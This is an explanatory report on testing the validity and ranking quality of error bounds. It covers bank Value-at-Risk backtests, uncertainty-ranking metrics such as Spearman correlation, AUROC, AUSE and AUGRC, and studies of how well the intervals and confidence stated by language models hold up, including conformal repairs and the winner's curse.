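In an earlier thesis on the same six banks, *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?*, Wang and Deng (2006) tried to find the right scale directly by shrinking each bank's bounds until a count test no longer found too few misses. Four banks needed a cut of more than half. The Bank of Montreal and the Royal Bank of Canada could have cut theirs by more than 80% and still passed. The Bank of Montreal had lost money on only 28 of 1,268 days, so a very small bound would have held on 99% of days.

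Some of this measured excess comes from the profit data used in the test. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson found in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* that most banks checked their models against profits that included fees and intraday trading. Fees are normally positive, so they make losses rarer and the bounds look looser. The Basel rules have required banks to exclude fee income from these tests since 2013.

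Two misses in 7,354 days are also too few to show whether a bound rises and falls with the risk, so a test of this has to compare the bound with the size of each day's profit or loss. Pérignon and Smith (2010) did this for five large banks in Canada, Europe and the United States, using daily data from 2001 to 2004. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) reports that Pérignon and Smith found conservative bounds and no evidence that these predicted the next day's volatility. Several studies of US banks' quarterly figures between 1994 and 2002 did find that larger bounds preceded larger profits or losses.

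O'Brien and Szerszen's own data on five large US banks include the 2007–2009 financial crisis. The correlation in the table is between the bound and the absolute size of the next day's profit or loss. Multiplying every bound by the same positive number doesn't change this correlation, just as it doesn't change a ranking. The relative size is the average bound divided by the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days in that period.

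| | Relative size before the crisis | Miss rate | Correlation | Relative size in the crisis | Miss rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 1.8 | 0.4% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 4.0% | 0.13 |
| Bank 2 | 2.3 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 10.0% | 0.07 |
| Bank 3 | 1.8 | 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.78 | 3.4% | 0.16 |
| Bank 4 | 3.5 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5.1% | −0.04 |
| Bank 5 | – | – | – | 0.53 | 2.7% | 0.39 |

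Before the crisis, the banks' bounds were about two to three and a half times too large, but for three of the four banks they were clearly correlated with the next day's result. O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated a simple alternative bound for each bank from its previous two years of profits and losses. These were much closer to the right size, with miss rates between 0.7% and 2.0%. Yet for three of the four banks, the bank's own bound had the higher correlation, probably because the banks recalculated their bounds daily for their current positions, while the alternative ignored those positions.

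These correlations are modest evidence about losses, because the banks lost money on only 8% to 17% of days before the crisis, so the absolute result was usually the size of a gain. A bound that rises when a bank trades more would correlate with larger gains even if it did not track changes in the risk of a loss.

In the crisis, every bank's bound was invalid. The bounds of banks 1, 3 and 5 were too small but still informative, because they were significantly correlated with the next day's result, while those of banks 2 and 4 were not. GARCH bounds had fewer misses than the banks' own in most cases, and their misses didn't cluster, but for most banks they were less correlated with the next day's result. They overreacted to single large swings, and the days that followed were often calmer than the bounds implied.

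The banks' bounds failed largely because they changed too slowly. During the crisis, changes lasting less than three months accounted for at least 80% of the variation in the size of daily results but only 10% to 22% of the variation in the bounds.

Bounds that were too large in quiet years also gave little protection later. Chen and Zheng (2010) counted 47 misses at five large Canadian banks during the financial crisis, close to the 43 expected. But 26 were at the Bank of Montreal and 16 at the Royal Bank of Canada, the two banks whose earlier bounds could have been cut by more than 80%. The other three banks had five misses between them. A scale factor calculated in the quiet years would have made the two banks' bounds far too small in the crisis.

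Incentives can make this kind of looseness worse. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* concludes that banks' own risk measures become "least informative precisely when they matter the most". It finds that when a bank's equity capital falls, its losses exceed its stated bounds more often in the next quarter, especially when the whole financial system is under stress. Regulators require less capital from a bank that reports a lower bound, so a bank has most reason to understate its risk when capital is scarce.

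## How is ranking quality measured, and what score is good?

Ranking scores differ in which mistakes they penalize most, so the same bounds can do well on one score and badly on another. Five cases are enough to show how the scores work. The table lists them from the smallest bound to the largest:

| Rank of the bound | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realized error | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

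The order is right except that the case with the second-smallest bound has the second-largest error.

Spearman's rank correlation, from 1904, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a case's two ranks. Here the errors have ranks 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5, the squared differences add up to 6, and ρ is 0.7. Kendall's τ, from the previous section, is 0.6, because eight of the ten pairs are in the right order.

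The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the bounds pick out large errors. The tester first sets a limit above which an error counts as large. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen large error has a larger bound than a randomly chosen small one, with ties counting as half. A ranking no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With a limit of 3.5, the errors of 4 and 10 are large, the bounds order four of the six pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 0.67. With a limit of 5, only the error of 10 is large and the AUROC is 1. Because the score depends on the limit, the tester should fix the limit before looking at the results. A classifier needs no limit, because each answer is either right or wrong.

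### Curves that leave out the most uncertain cases

A confidence curve, called a sparsification curve in computer vision, shows the average error of the remaining cases as the tester removes cases in order from largest bound to smallest. In the example, the average is 4 for all five cases, then 2.5, 2.33, 2.5 and 1 as cases are removed one by one. A good ranking produces a falling curve, but this one rises from 2.33 to 2.5 because the error of 4 is misplaced.

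The usual comparison is with an ideal curve, made by removing the cases in order of their actual errors, largest first. In this example, its values are 4, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. The area between the two curves is the AUSE (area under the sparsification error). *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that first divides both curves by the average error of all cases. With that formula, the AUSE here is 0.07, and a perfect ranking would score 0.

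The risk–coverage curve contains the same information in reverse. "Coverage" here means the acceptance rate, the share of cases in which a system acts or answers, not how often a bound holds. The vertical axis shows the selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all acceptance rates. With a limit of 3.5 in the example, the selective risk is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 as the system accepts one to five cases, so the AURC is 0.30. The best possible order would give 0.13.

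If the risk is the average size of the error instead of the share of failures, the risk–coverage curve is the confidence curve with its horizontal axis reversed. The AUSE is then the difference between the AURC and its ideal value, divided by the average error.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that selective risk is useful at a fixed acceptance rate but shouldn't be averaged over all rates, as the AURC does. When the system accepts only a few cases, a single failure among them makes the selective risk very high. With 1,000 cases, a failure in the most trusted position adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as a failure in the middle of the ranking.

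Their alternative is the generalized risk, which is the number of accepted failures divided by the number of all cases. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a system that sends uncertain images to a radiologist, and defines generalized risk as the share of all images that the system accepts and misclassifies. The AUGRC is the area under the generalized risk curve. In this measure, a failure ranked as most trusted counts only twice as much as one ranked in the middle.

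AURC and AUGRC can disagree about which ranking is better. Suppose a system makes two failures in ten cases, and position 1 is the most trusted:

| Positions of the failures | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

More pairs are in the right order when the failures are in positions 1 and 10 than when they are in positions 4 and 5. AUROC and AUGRC are therefore better for the first ranking, but AURC is better for the second. Traub and colleagues regard such reversals as a flaw. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the order of the methods on five of the datasets. But AURC would order the two rankings correctly for a system that accepts only the three most trusted cases, since it would reject the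 failures in positions 4 and 5. The selective risk at that acceptance rate would show this more directly than AURC or AUGRC.

For right-or-wrong errors, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy p and the AUROC, as *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out:

AUGRC = p(1−p)(1−AUROC) + ½(1−p)²

In the five-case example, p is 0.6 and the AUGRC is 0.16. Two confidence scores for the same classifier have the same p, so AUROC and AUGRC always rank them in the same order. AUGRC therefore adds information beyond AUROC only when the systems differ in accuracy.

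Small differences in the calculation can also matter. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, joins the points of the generalized risk curve with straight lines, which gives the 0.16. Averaging the five values gives 0.20. The difference is the overall error rate divided by twice the number of cases, so it can change which of two classifiers with different error rates scores better. Ties also need a rule, because otherwise the score can depend on the order in which the file lists the tied cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages the score over all orders of those cases.

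### Why a perfect score is out of reach

Even a correct uncertainty gives only the spread of possible errors, not the size of any particular error. Pernot points out that large errors should come with large uncertainties, but a small error can come with either a small or a large one. A Spearman correlation of 1 between uncertainty and error size is therefore not a realistic target.

If errors are normal, we can calculate how high the correlation can go. Write each error as e = σ|Z|, where σ is the true spread for that case and Z is a standard normal number independent of σ. Taking logarithms gives

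ln e = ln σ + ln|Z|

The last term is pure chance. Its variance is π²/8, or about 1.23, because ln Z² has variance π²/2 and ln|Z| is half of it. Let s be the standard deviation of ln σ over the cases. Since the two terms are independent, the variance of ln e is s² + π²/8, and its covariance with ln σ is s². The correlation between the log uncertainty and the log error is therefore

s / √(s² + π²/8)

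No correct uncertainty can do better than this on average. The table shows the ceiling for three values of s. The Spearman and pair columns also assume that the uncertainties follow a log-normal distribution.

| s | Typical variation in σ | Correlation of logs | Spearman | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | factor of 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 59% |
| 0.5 | factor of 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 66% |
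| 1 | factor of 2.7 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 76% |

The correlation of logs would reach 0.9 only if the uncertainties varied by a factor of about ten in each direction. In Pernot's experience, valid sets of uncertainties reach correlations of only about 0.5, which fits uncertainties that vary slightly more than those in the middle row.

The ceiling is much higher if each case has many errors to average. With s = 0.5 and ten independent errors per case, the correlation between the log uncertainty and the log of the root mean square error can reach 0.90 instead of 0.41. This probably helps to explain the strong results in *Uncertainty-guided active learning for surrogate prediction of stream-finishing wear fields* (2026), which predicts wear on the surface of a metal part. It measures accuracy over all the small triangles that make up the surface, and finds rank correlations of −0.77 and −0.82 between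 uncertainty and accuracy. (They are negative because accuracy should fall as uncertainty rises.)

A low score can come from the data rather than the method. *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) tested many uncertainty methods on five datasets. A network that outputs its own variance had a Spearman correlation of about 0.65 on a property computed from a formula, but only about 0.1 on measured lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat). No method did well on lipophilicity. Its measurements are noisy and span a narrow range, so Hirschfeld and colleagues did not necessarily expect a good ranking.

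Whatever the reason, the ranking on lipophilicity was useless. The quarter of predictions with the smallest uncertainties had a larger root mean square error than the whole test set. On the computed property, the most certain quarter had an error 75% below that of the whole set. The ceiling shows whether a better uncertainty estimate could improve the ranking, but a user who depends on the ranking still needs a high score.

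### A reference simulated from the stated uncertainties

The ideal confidence curve is unattainable for the same reason. If all errors come from the same normal distribution, no uncertainty estimate can rank them, and the best achievable curve is flat. Yet the ideal curve for root mean square error falls to 38% of its starting value once half the cases are removed.

Pernot proposed replacing the ideal curve with one simulated from the stated uncertainties:

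1. For each case, draw an artificial error from a distribution centred on zero, with the stated uncertainty as its standard deviation.
2. Compute the confidence curve for the artificial errors.
3. Repeat this about 500 times. The average curve is the reference, and the middle 95% of the curves form a band around it.
4. Check whether the curve for the real errors stays within the band.

Pernot demonstrated this on two synthetic datasets with the same 1,000 uncertainties. In the first, each error came from a normal distribution with the stated uncertainty as its standard deviation. The confidence curve followed the reference curve but was far from the ideal one. In the second, all errors came from a single normal distribution, so the uncertainties contained no information about the errors. The reference curve still fell, but the confidence curve did not.

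The simulated reference also tests the size of the uncertainties. Doubling every uncertainty leaves the real curve unchanged but doubles the height of the reference, so the test could detect the overestimated uncertainties in the diffusion data described earlier.

Pernot recommends the root mean square error for these curves because its reference depends only on the standard deviations. To use the mean absolute error, the tester would also have to know the shape of the error distribution. The width of the band depends on that shape with either measure, so a curve just outside the band is weak evidence of a fault.

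Confidence curves can also reveal problems that grouping the cases would hide. For one perovskite dataset, the curve dropped suddenly to zero near its end because some errors were no larger than 10⁻⁸, although their stated uncertainties were all around 0.01. An earlier check with 15 groups had not revealed them. For a model of diffusion data, the curve was flat at first and became erratic after about 65% of the cases had been removed. Pernot concluded that this model's uncertainties should not be trusted for choosing new training data.

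But a real curve can match its reference even when the ranking isn't useful. If a model assigns the same correct uncertainty to every case, both curves are flat, so they match even though the cases aren't ranked. A tester choosing between two uncertainty estimates for the same predictions should therefore also look at how far each real curve falls.

### The dispute over Spearman's correlation

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against using Spearman's correlation to judge uncertainties. They compared it with the AUSE, a calibration error (how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies) and the negative log-likelihood (which penalizes a model for giving low probability to what happened). They tested two kinds of model on four synthetic datasets: one with constant noise, one with input-dependent noise, one with two possible outcomes per input, and one with a gap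 in the training data. They also tested a network that estimates depth from pairs of images.

They found the calibration error the most stable and the easiest to interpret. All four measures became stable with more than about 1,000 test cases, but Spearman's correlation settled near zero, and they recommend using the AUSE instead.

However, the reported Spearman values are probably wrong. On the dataset with varying noise, even the true distribution scored only 0.028. The noise there has a standard deviation of 0.4 · |cos(1.5πx)|, for which s is about 0.91. This gives a ceiling of 0.63 for the correlation of logs and an expected Spearman correlation of about 0.53. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues attribute the low value to a region where the uncertainties are similar but the errors differ widely, but the calculation behind the 0.53 already includes that region.

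The dataset with two outcomes shows the contradiction more clearly. An ensemble of networks predicted the average of the two outcomes, so its error was close to half the distance between them, which the ensemble could estimate. Its AUSE was 0.007, close to perfect, while a useless ranking would have scored about 0.44. Yet its reported Spearman correlation was −0.04, and a rank correlation can't be near zero when the uncertainty puts the errors in almost perfect order.

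A common programming mistake would produce this pattern. Many sorting functions return each sorted case's position in the original list, not its rank. Correlating those positions gives values near zero in large samples even if the two rankings agree fairly well. Whatever the cause, these results are not a good reason to abandon Spearman's correlation.

The AUSE also has no fixed value that is good. The true distribution scored 0.59 with constant noise and 0.23 with varying noise, although its uncertainties were correct in both cases. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues acknowledge that the AUSE can show which model is better, but not how good that model is.

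*Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) makes a better case against relying on rank correlation. The correlation expected from correct uncertainties differed greatly among nine chemistry and materials datasets. It also depended on the assumed shape of the error distribution, and the errors were clearly not normal in at least seven of the datasets. Pernot concludes that a tester who doesn't know the true shape can only check that the correlation is positive, and that the dataset with the highest correlation doesn't necessarily have the best uncertainties.

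This seems too strict for a rough check. If the errors follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the ceiling for the correlation of logs at s = 0.5 drops only from 0.41 to 0.40. That difference could matter in a precise test on thousands of cases, but a score of 0.1 would be poor under either assumption.

People who use uncertainty to choose which cases to examine next say they need only the order of the uncertainties. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026) repeatedly adds the samples with the highest uncertainty to its training data, and argues that the uncertainties don't have to be numerically accurate for this. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) predicts air pressure on car bodies. For one body style, the errors were typically 4.3 times the uncertainties from a method called dropout, but the rank correlation was still 0.56,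 which is respectable given the ceiling on rank correlation.

This reply is convincing about calibration, but it doesn't show that Spearman's correlation is the best measure for the purpose. The correlation gives weight to the whole order, while the user only examines the top of the list. Checking what the top choices turn out to be is a more direct test.

In *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) measured ranking quality for a model of the forces between atoms. On lithium chloride, a correction that varied with each atom's surroundings raised the Spearman correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error from 0.386 to 0.589. In a catalyst simulation, they checked how often the configuration with the highest uncertainty also had the largest error. The correction raised this rate from 30% to 70% among three configurations,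 and from 0% to 50% among five. Random choice would succeed 33% and 20% of the time, so the uncorrected uncertainties were no better than guessing. These percentages could come from as few as 30 configurations in total, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

An even more direct test is whether the chosen cases improve the model. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (Navabi and Takoudis, 2026) places each new measurement where its model is least certain. In simulations, this gave more accurate curves than random placement, but only slightly more accurate ones than a fixed grid with logarithmic spacing. Anyone who justifies an uncertainty estimate by its use in choosing data should compare it with a simple fixed plan, which may do almost as well.

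In simulations, a tester can also avoid the ceiling by comparing the stated uncertainty with the true uncertainty rather than a single error. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) does this for models used to choose where to drill next. It computes the rank correlation between each model's uncertainty map and a reference map of the true uncertainty, so a score of 1 is possible in principle.

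### Which score to use, and how precisely to state it

The right score depends on what someone will do with the ranking:

| Use | Suitable score | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which cases to measure next | Errors of the top choices, or improvement after retraining; Spearman as a quick check | Random choice or a fixed plan; the ceiling for Spearman |
| Flag errors above a known limit | AUROC | 0.5 for a useless ranking |
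| Accept a fixed share of cases | Selective risk at that acceptance rate | The error rate for all cases |
| Compare classifiers before the acceptance rate is known | AUGRC | Half the error rate, the value for a random order |
| Check that the stated uncertainties explain the order | Confidence curve with root mean square error | The simulated reference and its band |

Choosing a method by its area under the curve can be a mistake if the acceptance rate is already known. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method with a good area that is better at acceptance rates of 50% to 70% but worse at 80%, so it would be the wrong choice for a system that accepts 80% of cases.

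The bootstrap is the simplest way to put a confidence interval on any of these scores. The tester draws cases from the test set with replacement, as many as the set contains, and recomputes the score. The tester repeats this several thousand times and reports the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. *Not Just How Much, But Where* uses 200 repetitions, which leaves only five results beyond each end of the interval, so the ends are imprecise. If cases come in groups, the tester should draw whole groups instead of single cases.

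Estimating a rank correlation precisely takes a fairly large test set. For a Spearman correlation of 0.4, the 95% interval is roughly 0.21 to 0.56 with 100 cases and 0.34 to 0.45 with 1,000. The precision of an AUROC depends most on the number of large errors. With 1,000 cases of which only 20 have large errors, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92.

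To compare two uncertainty estimates, the tester should score both on the same resampled cases and report an interval for the difference. Separate intervals can overlap even when one estimate is clearly better, because hard cases lower both scores together. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* applies the same idea to simulated worlds by calculating the difference between two methods within each world, then resampling those differences 20,000 times.

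Comparing rankings can also take far more labelled data than comparing accuracy. If two classifiers give the same answer for a case, its true label can affect which one ranks better but not which one is more accurate. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama found that labelling only the cases where the classifiers disagreed always settled which was more accurate, but never which had the lower AUGRC. Settling the AUGRC comparison with certainty took at least 56% to 57% of the labels on average, even if the cases to label were chosen as well as possible.

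## How well do the error bounds that language models state hold up?

A language model will state a bound on its own error if asked. Testers usually request a lower and an upper limit that should contain the true answer with a given probability. *QuantSightBench*, for example, prompts models for a median and the lower and upper limits of a 90% interval. Testers then count how often the true value falls inside the interval, and often also compute the interval score, which adds the interval's width to a penalty for misses.

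Nothing in this procedure ensures that the interval is valid. The model generates the limits as text, like the rest of its answer, so only a test can show how often the interval contains the true value.

### The FermiEval test

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a test called FermiEval from questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The questions come from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and each has a power of ten as its reference answer (10¹³ for the pennies). There are 500 training questions and 500 test questions. The researchers prompt the model to reason briefly and end with two whole numbers, L and U, which stand for the interval from 10ᴸ to 10ᵁ.

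The main results cover three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok. Their 99% intervals contained the reference answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The reference answers are themselves rough estimates, so some misses may come from errors in the reference.

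Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with a hypothesis they call the perception tunnel. Suppose the model's knowledge implies a full probability distribution for the answer, but each response uses only a slice of it. The slice holds a share β of the total probability, and its position is random. The model then reports the α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles of the slice as if the slice were the whole distribution. The stated interval therefore contains only this share of the full distribution:

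β · (1−α)

With β = 0.65, coverage would be 59% at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level, and it could never exceed 65%. GPT-4o-mini's results roughly fit this pattern.

The hypothesis also implies a remedy, asking the model the same question many times. The slices would land in different places, and the α/2 quantile of all the stated lower limits would approach the correct lower limit, whatever β is. The upper limits can be corrected in the same way. Epstein and colleagues prove this under their assumptions, but their experiments test other remedies. If a model gave nearly the same narrow interval every time, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

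Their main repair is a version of split conformal prediction. For each calibration question, they compute how far the reference answer y lies outside the stated interval (a negative number if it lies inside):

s = max(L − y, y − U)

They take the usual quantile q of these distances and widen every new interval by q at both ends. If they calibrate on all 500 training questions, q at the 99% level is the fifth-largest distance.

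The repair brought coverage close to the nominal level for all three models. It also improved the average interval score:

| Nominal level | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

(The abstract gives the last reduction as 54%, but the scores in the paper average to 59%.)

The scores at the 99% level are poor even after the repair. The score formula uses the exponents, and Epstein and colleagues kept only questions with answers between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰. An interval covering that whole range would always contain the answer and would score 200. The models' raw 99% intervals scored between 238 and 322, worse than this uninformative interval. The repaired intervals scored between 109 and 125, no better than intervals that always contain the answer but span more than 100 powers of ten. A few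 questions with enormous errors are probably responsible, because at this level they determine how much the repair widens every interval.

Another repair needs no calibration questions. It uses the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigns to each whole number as the start of its answer, and collects the most probable numbers until their combined probability exceeds the nominal level. This raised coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. However, the method doesn't guarantee coverage, and at the 90% level its interval score was worse than that of the raw intervals.

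### Newer models

In three tests from 2026, more recent models were asked for intervals. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. *QuantSightBench* has 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles, and in its main test the models can search older articles. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the research plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and had them forecast the results.

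| Test | Models | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| *QuantSightBench* | Eleven, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Vivalt | GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65.3% |
| Vivalt | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 74.7% to 82.9% |

Vivalt found no statistically significant departure from 80% coverage for the five newer models. This is the best evidence that language models can state intervals of about the right size. But the questions come from 36 papers, and from only 21 for GPT-6 Astra. Errors on questions about the same paper can be correlated, so the test could fail to detect coverage several points below 80%.

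The evidence is mixed on whether Vivalt's questions were easier to bound than those in *QuantSightBench*. GPT-5.1's coverage was about 15 points too low in both tests, which suggests they were not. But Claude Opus 4.6's coverage was close to nominal in Vivalt's test and 16 points too low in *QuantSightBench*, which suggests they were. The tests also used different confidence levels, and an 80% interval depends less on rare outcomes than a 90% one. When *QuantSightBench* tested three models at 80%, 90% and 95%, the shortfall grew with the level.

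The very low coverage that Hobor and colleagues found may come partly from the wording. In their sample prompt, they request "a 95% confidence interval" around a survey statistic. A model could reasonably answer with the sampling error of a large survey, which is much smaller than its own uncertainty about the number. Capability still mattered, as Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% coverage and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5%. More reasoning effort had no consistent effect. In *QuantSightBench*, naming the 90% level in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75%.

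Many tests instead measure how confident a model is that its answer is right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% on questions whose evidence was not buried, and 83% of its answers were correct. On those questions, Claude Fable 5 averaged 92% confidence and got 89% right. When the evidence was buried, it averaged 88% confidence and got 81% right. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found two GPT-6 models overconfident by 16 and 18 percentage points when they judged whether a text contained a hallucination.

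Asking a model for its confidence can also produce figures that contradict each other. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected confidences for all four options of multiple-choice questions, which should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 135% to 243% when the user had proposed the answer and 198% to 315% when the model had.

Overconfidence therefore persists in models from the second half of 2026, but not in every model or on every task.

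### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six question sets. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam, where they got 59% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

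These sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The tester sets the size of the bound, and the model supplies the confidence level. US life tables give the actual probability that each guess falls within the bound, which is far more informative than a single hit or miss.

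On average, the models stated a 34.2% probability that a guess was within one year, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The stated probability rose by 46 points while the actual one rose by 82. Confidence that varies too little with difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if it is correct on average.

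Most of the overconfidence came from the six models not marketed as reasoning models. Their confidence on LifeEval averaged 66.5%, against an actual 52.8%. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence, against an actual 54.2%, and their overconfidence increased much less with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case, as its confidence hardly changed between easy and hard questions.

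Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *QuantSightBench*, coverage was about 86% when the model finished after one round of searching and 65% after five, probably because models search longer on harder questions. Coverage was also above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. That comparison is weaker evidence because grouping questions by the true value lowers coverage among extreme outcomes even for well-calibrated intervals.

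### Does the width rank the errors?

An overconfident model could still give wider intervals where its errors are larger. Vivalt divided the forecasts into five groups by interval width, and the wider groups generally had larger average errors. The widths therefore contain some information about the errors, but group averages don't show how often, of two individual forecasts, the one with the wider interval has the larger error.

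*QuantSightBench* reports a positive relation between interval width and error for all eleven models. However, it divides both by the true value, which can create a relation where there is none. Suppose a model gives the interval 80 to 120 for two quantities whose true values are 50 and 150. Both intervals are 40 wide, and both midpoints are off by 50. Dividing by the true value gives a width of 0.8 and an error of 1.0 for the first quantity, and 0.27 and 0.33 for the second, so width seems to rise with error even though neither differed before the division.

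*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) points out another link that is partly automatic. If the estimate and the true value both lie inside the interval, the error can't exceed the interval's width. A narrow interval that contains both must therefore have a small error, so some of the apparent ranking quality only reflects coverage.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reports rank correlations between stated uncertainty and actual error for older models such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. Stated uncertainty predicted error well on US health statistics, but not reliably on salaries or company finances. The correlations differed more between these subjects than between models, so a good result on one subject is little reason to trust the ranking on another.

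Models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones moderately well. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The correlation can be this high because LifeEval compares stated confidence with true probabilities instead of single outcomes. But the difficulty of a LifeEval question is obvious from the question itself, since a one-year margin is harder than a 20-year margin, so the result doesn't show that a model can tell when it lacks knowledge.

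### What a repair promises on other questions

A conformal repair guarantees average coverage on new questions that are exchangeable with the calibration questions, provided the model and prompt stay the same. Hobor and colleagues fitted a separate repair for each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset. They divided each error by the width of the stated interval, took a quantile q of these ratios, and set the new interval to the model's estimate plus or minus q times the stated width. Coverage was close to 95% for most combinations.

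The repair made the intervals much wider. Typical values of q were between 2 and 5, which Hobor and colleagues describe as making the intervals 2 to 5 times as wide. Their formula puts q widths on each side, so the repaired intervals are actually 4 to 10 times as wide. They also recommend at least 15 calibration questions per group, but a finite interval with a 95% guarantee requires at least 19.

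Hobor and colleagues warn, with good reason, that the repair may not work for groups they did not calibrate separately. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence among the decision models, and the model for only 15%. Renda and colleagues found that stated uncertainties were too small for company finances and too large for salaries, so a repair fitted on company finances would make the salary uncertainties even larger.

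If the errors in the *QuantSightBench* results follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, intervals would have to be 1.11 times as wide to reach 90% coverage on questions with one round of searching, and 1.76 times as wide on those with five. Widening the five-round intervals by a factor of only 1.11 would raise their coverage from 65% to about 70%. A factor of 1.76 would give the one-round intervals about 99% coverage, making them valid but wider than necessary.

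A model's overconfidence can vary with the form of the question. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, found that Llama-3.1-70B stated 95% confidence on questions with one correct answer and got 48% right. On questions with six acceptable answers, it stated 92% and got 62% right. Subtracting the 47-point gap on single-answer questions from that 92% would give 45%, about 16 points too low.

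These repairs also do little to improve the ranking, because they don't change the order of the widths within a dataset. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and that common repairs reduced calibration error but not these contradictions.

A developer should therefore take the calibration questions from the system's actual use, and measure coverage separately on the hard ones.

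## Do coverage and ranking survive new conditions and selection?

Suppose a system estimates the value of ten options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The options are equally good, their errors are independent with the same distribution, and each estimate has a 95% bound on how much too high it may be. The chosen option then has the largest overestimate, so its bound holds only if all ten bounds hold, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

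Each of the ten bounds is valid, and a test on randomly chosen options would show 95% coverage. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten estimates is too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, nearly the 95% bound of 1.64. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the optimizer's curse, which statisticians also call the winner's curse.

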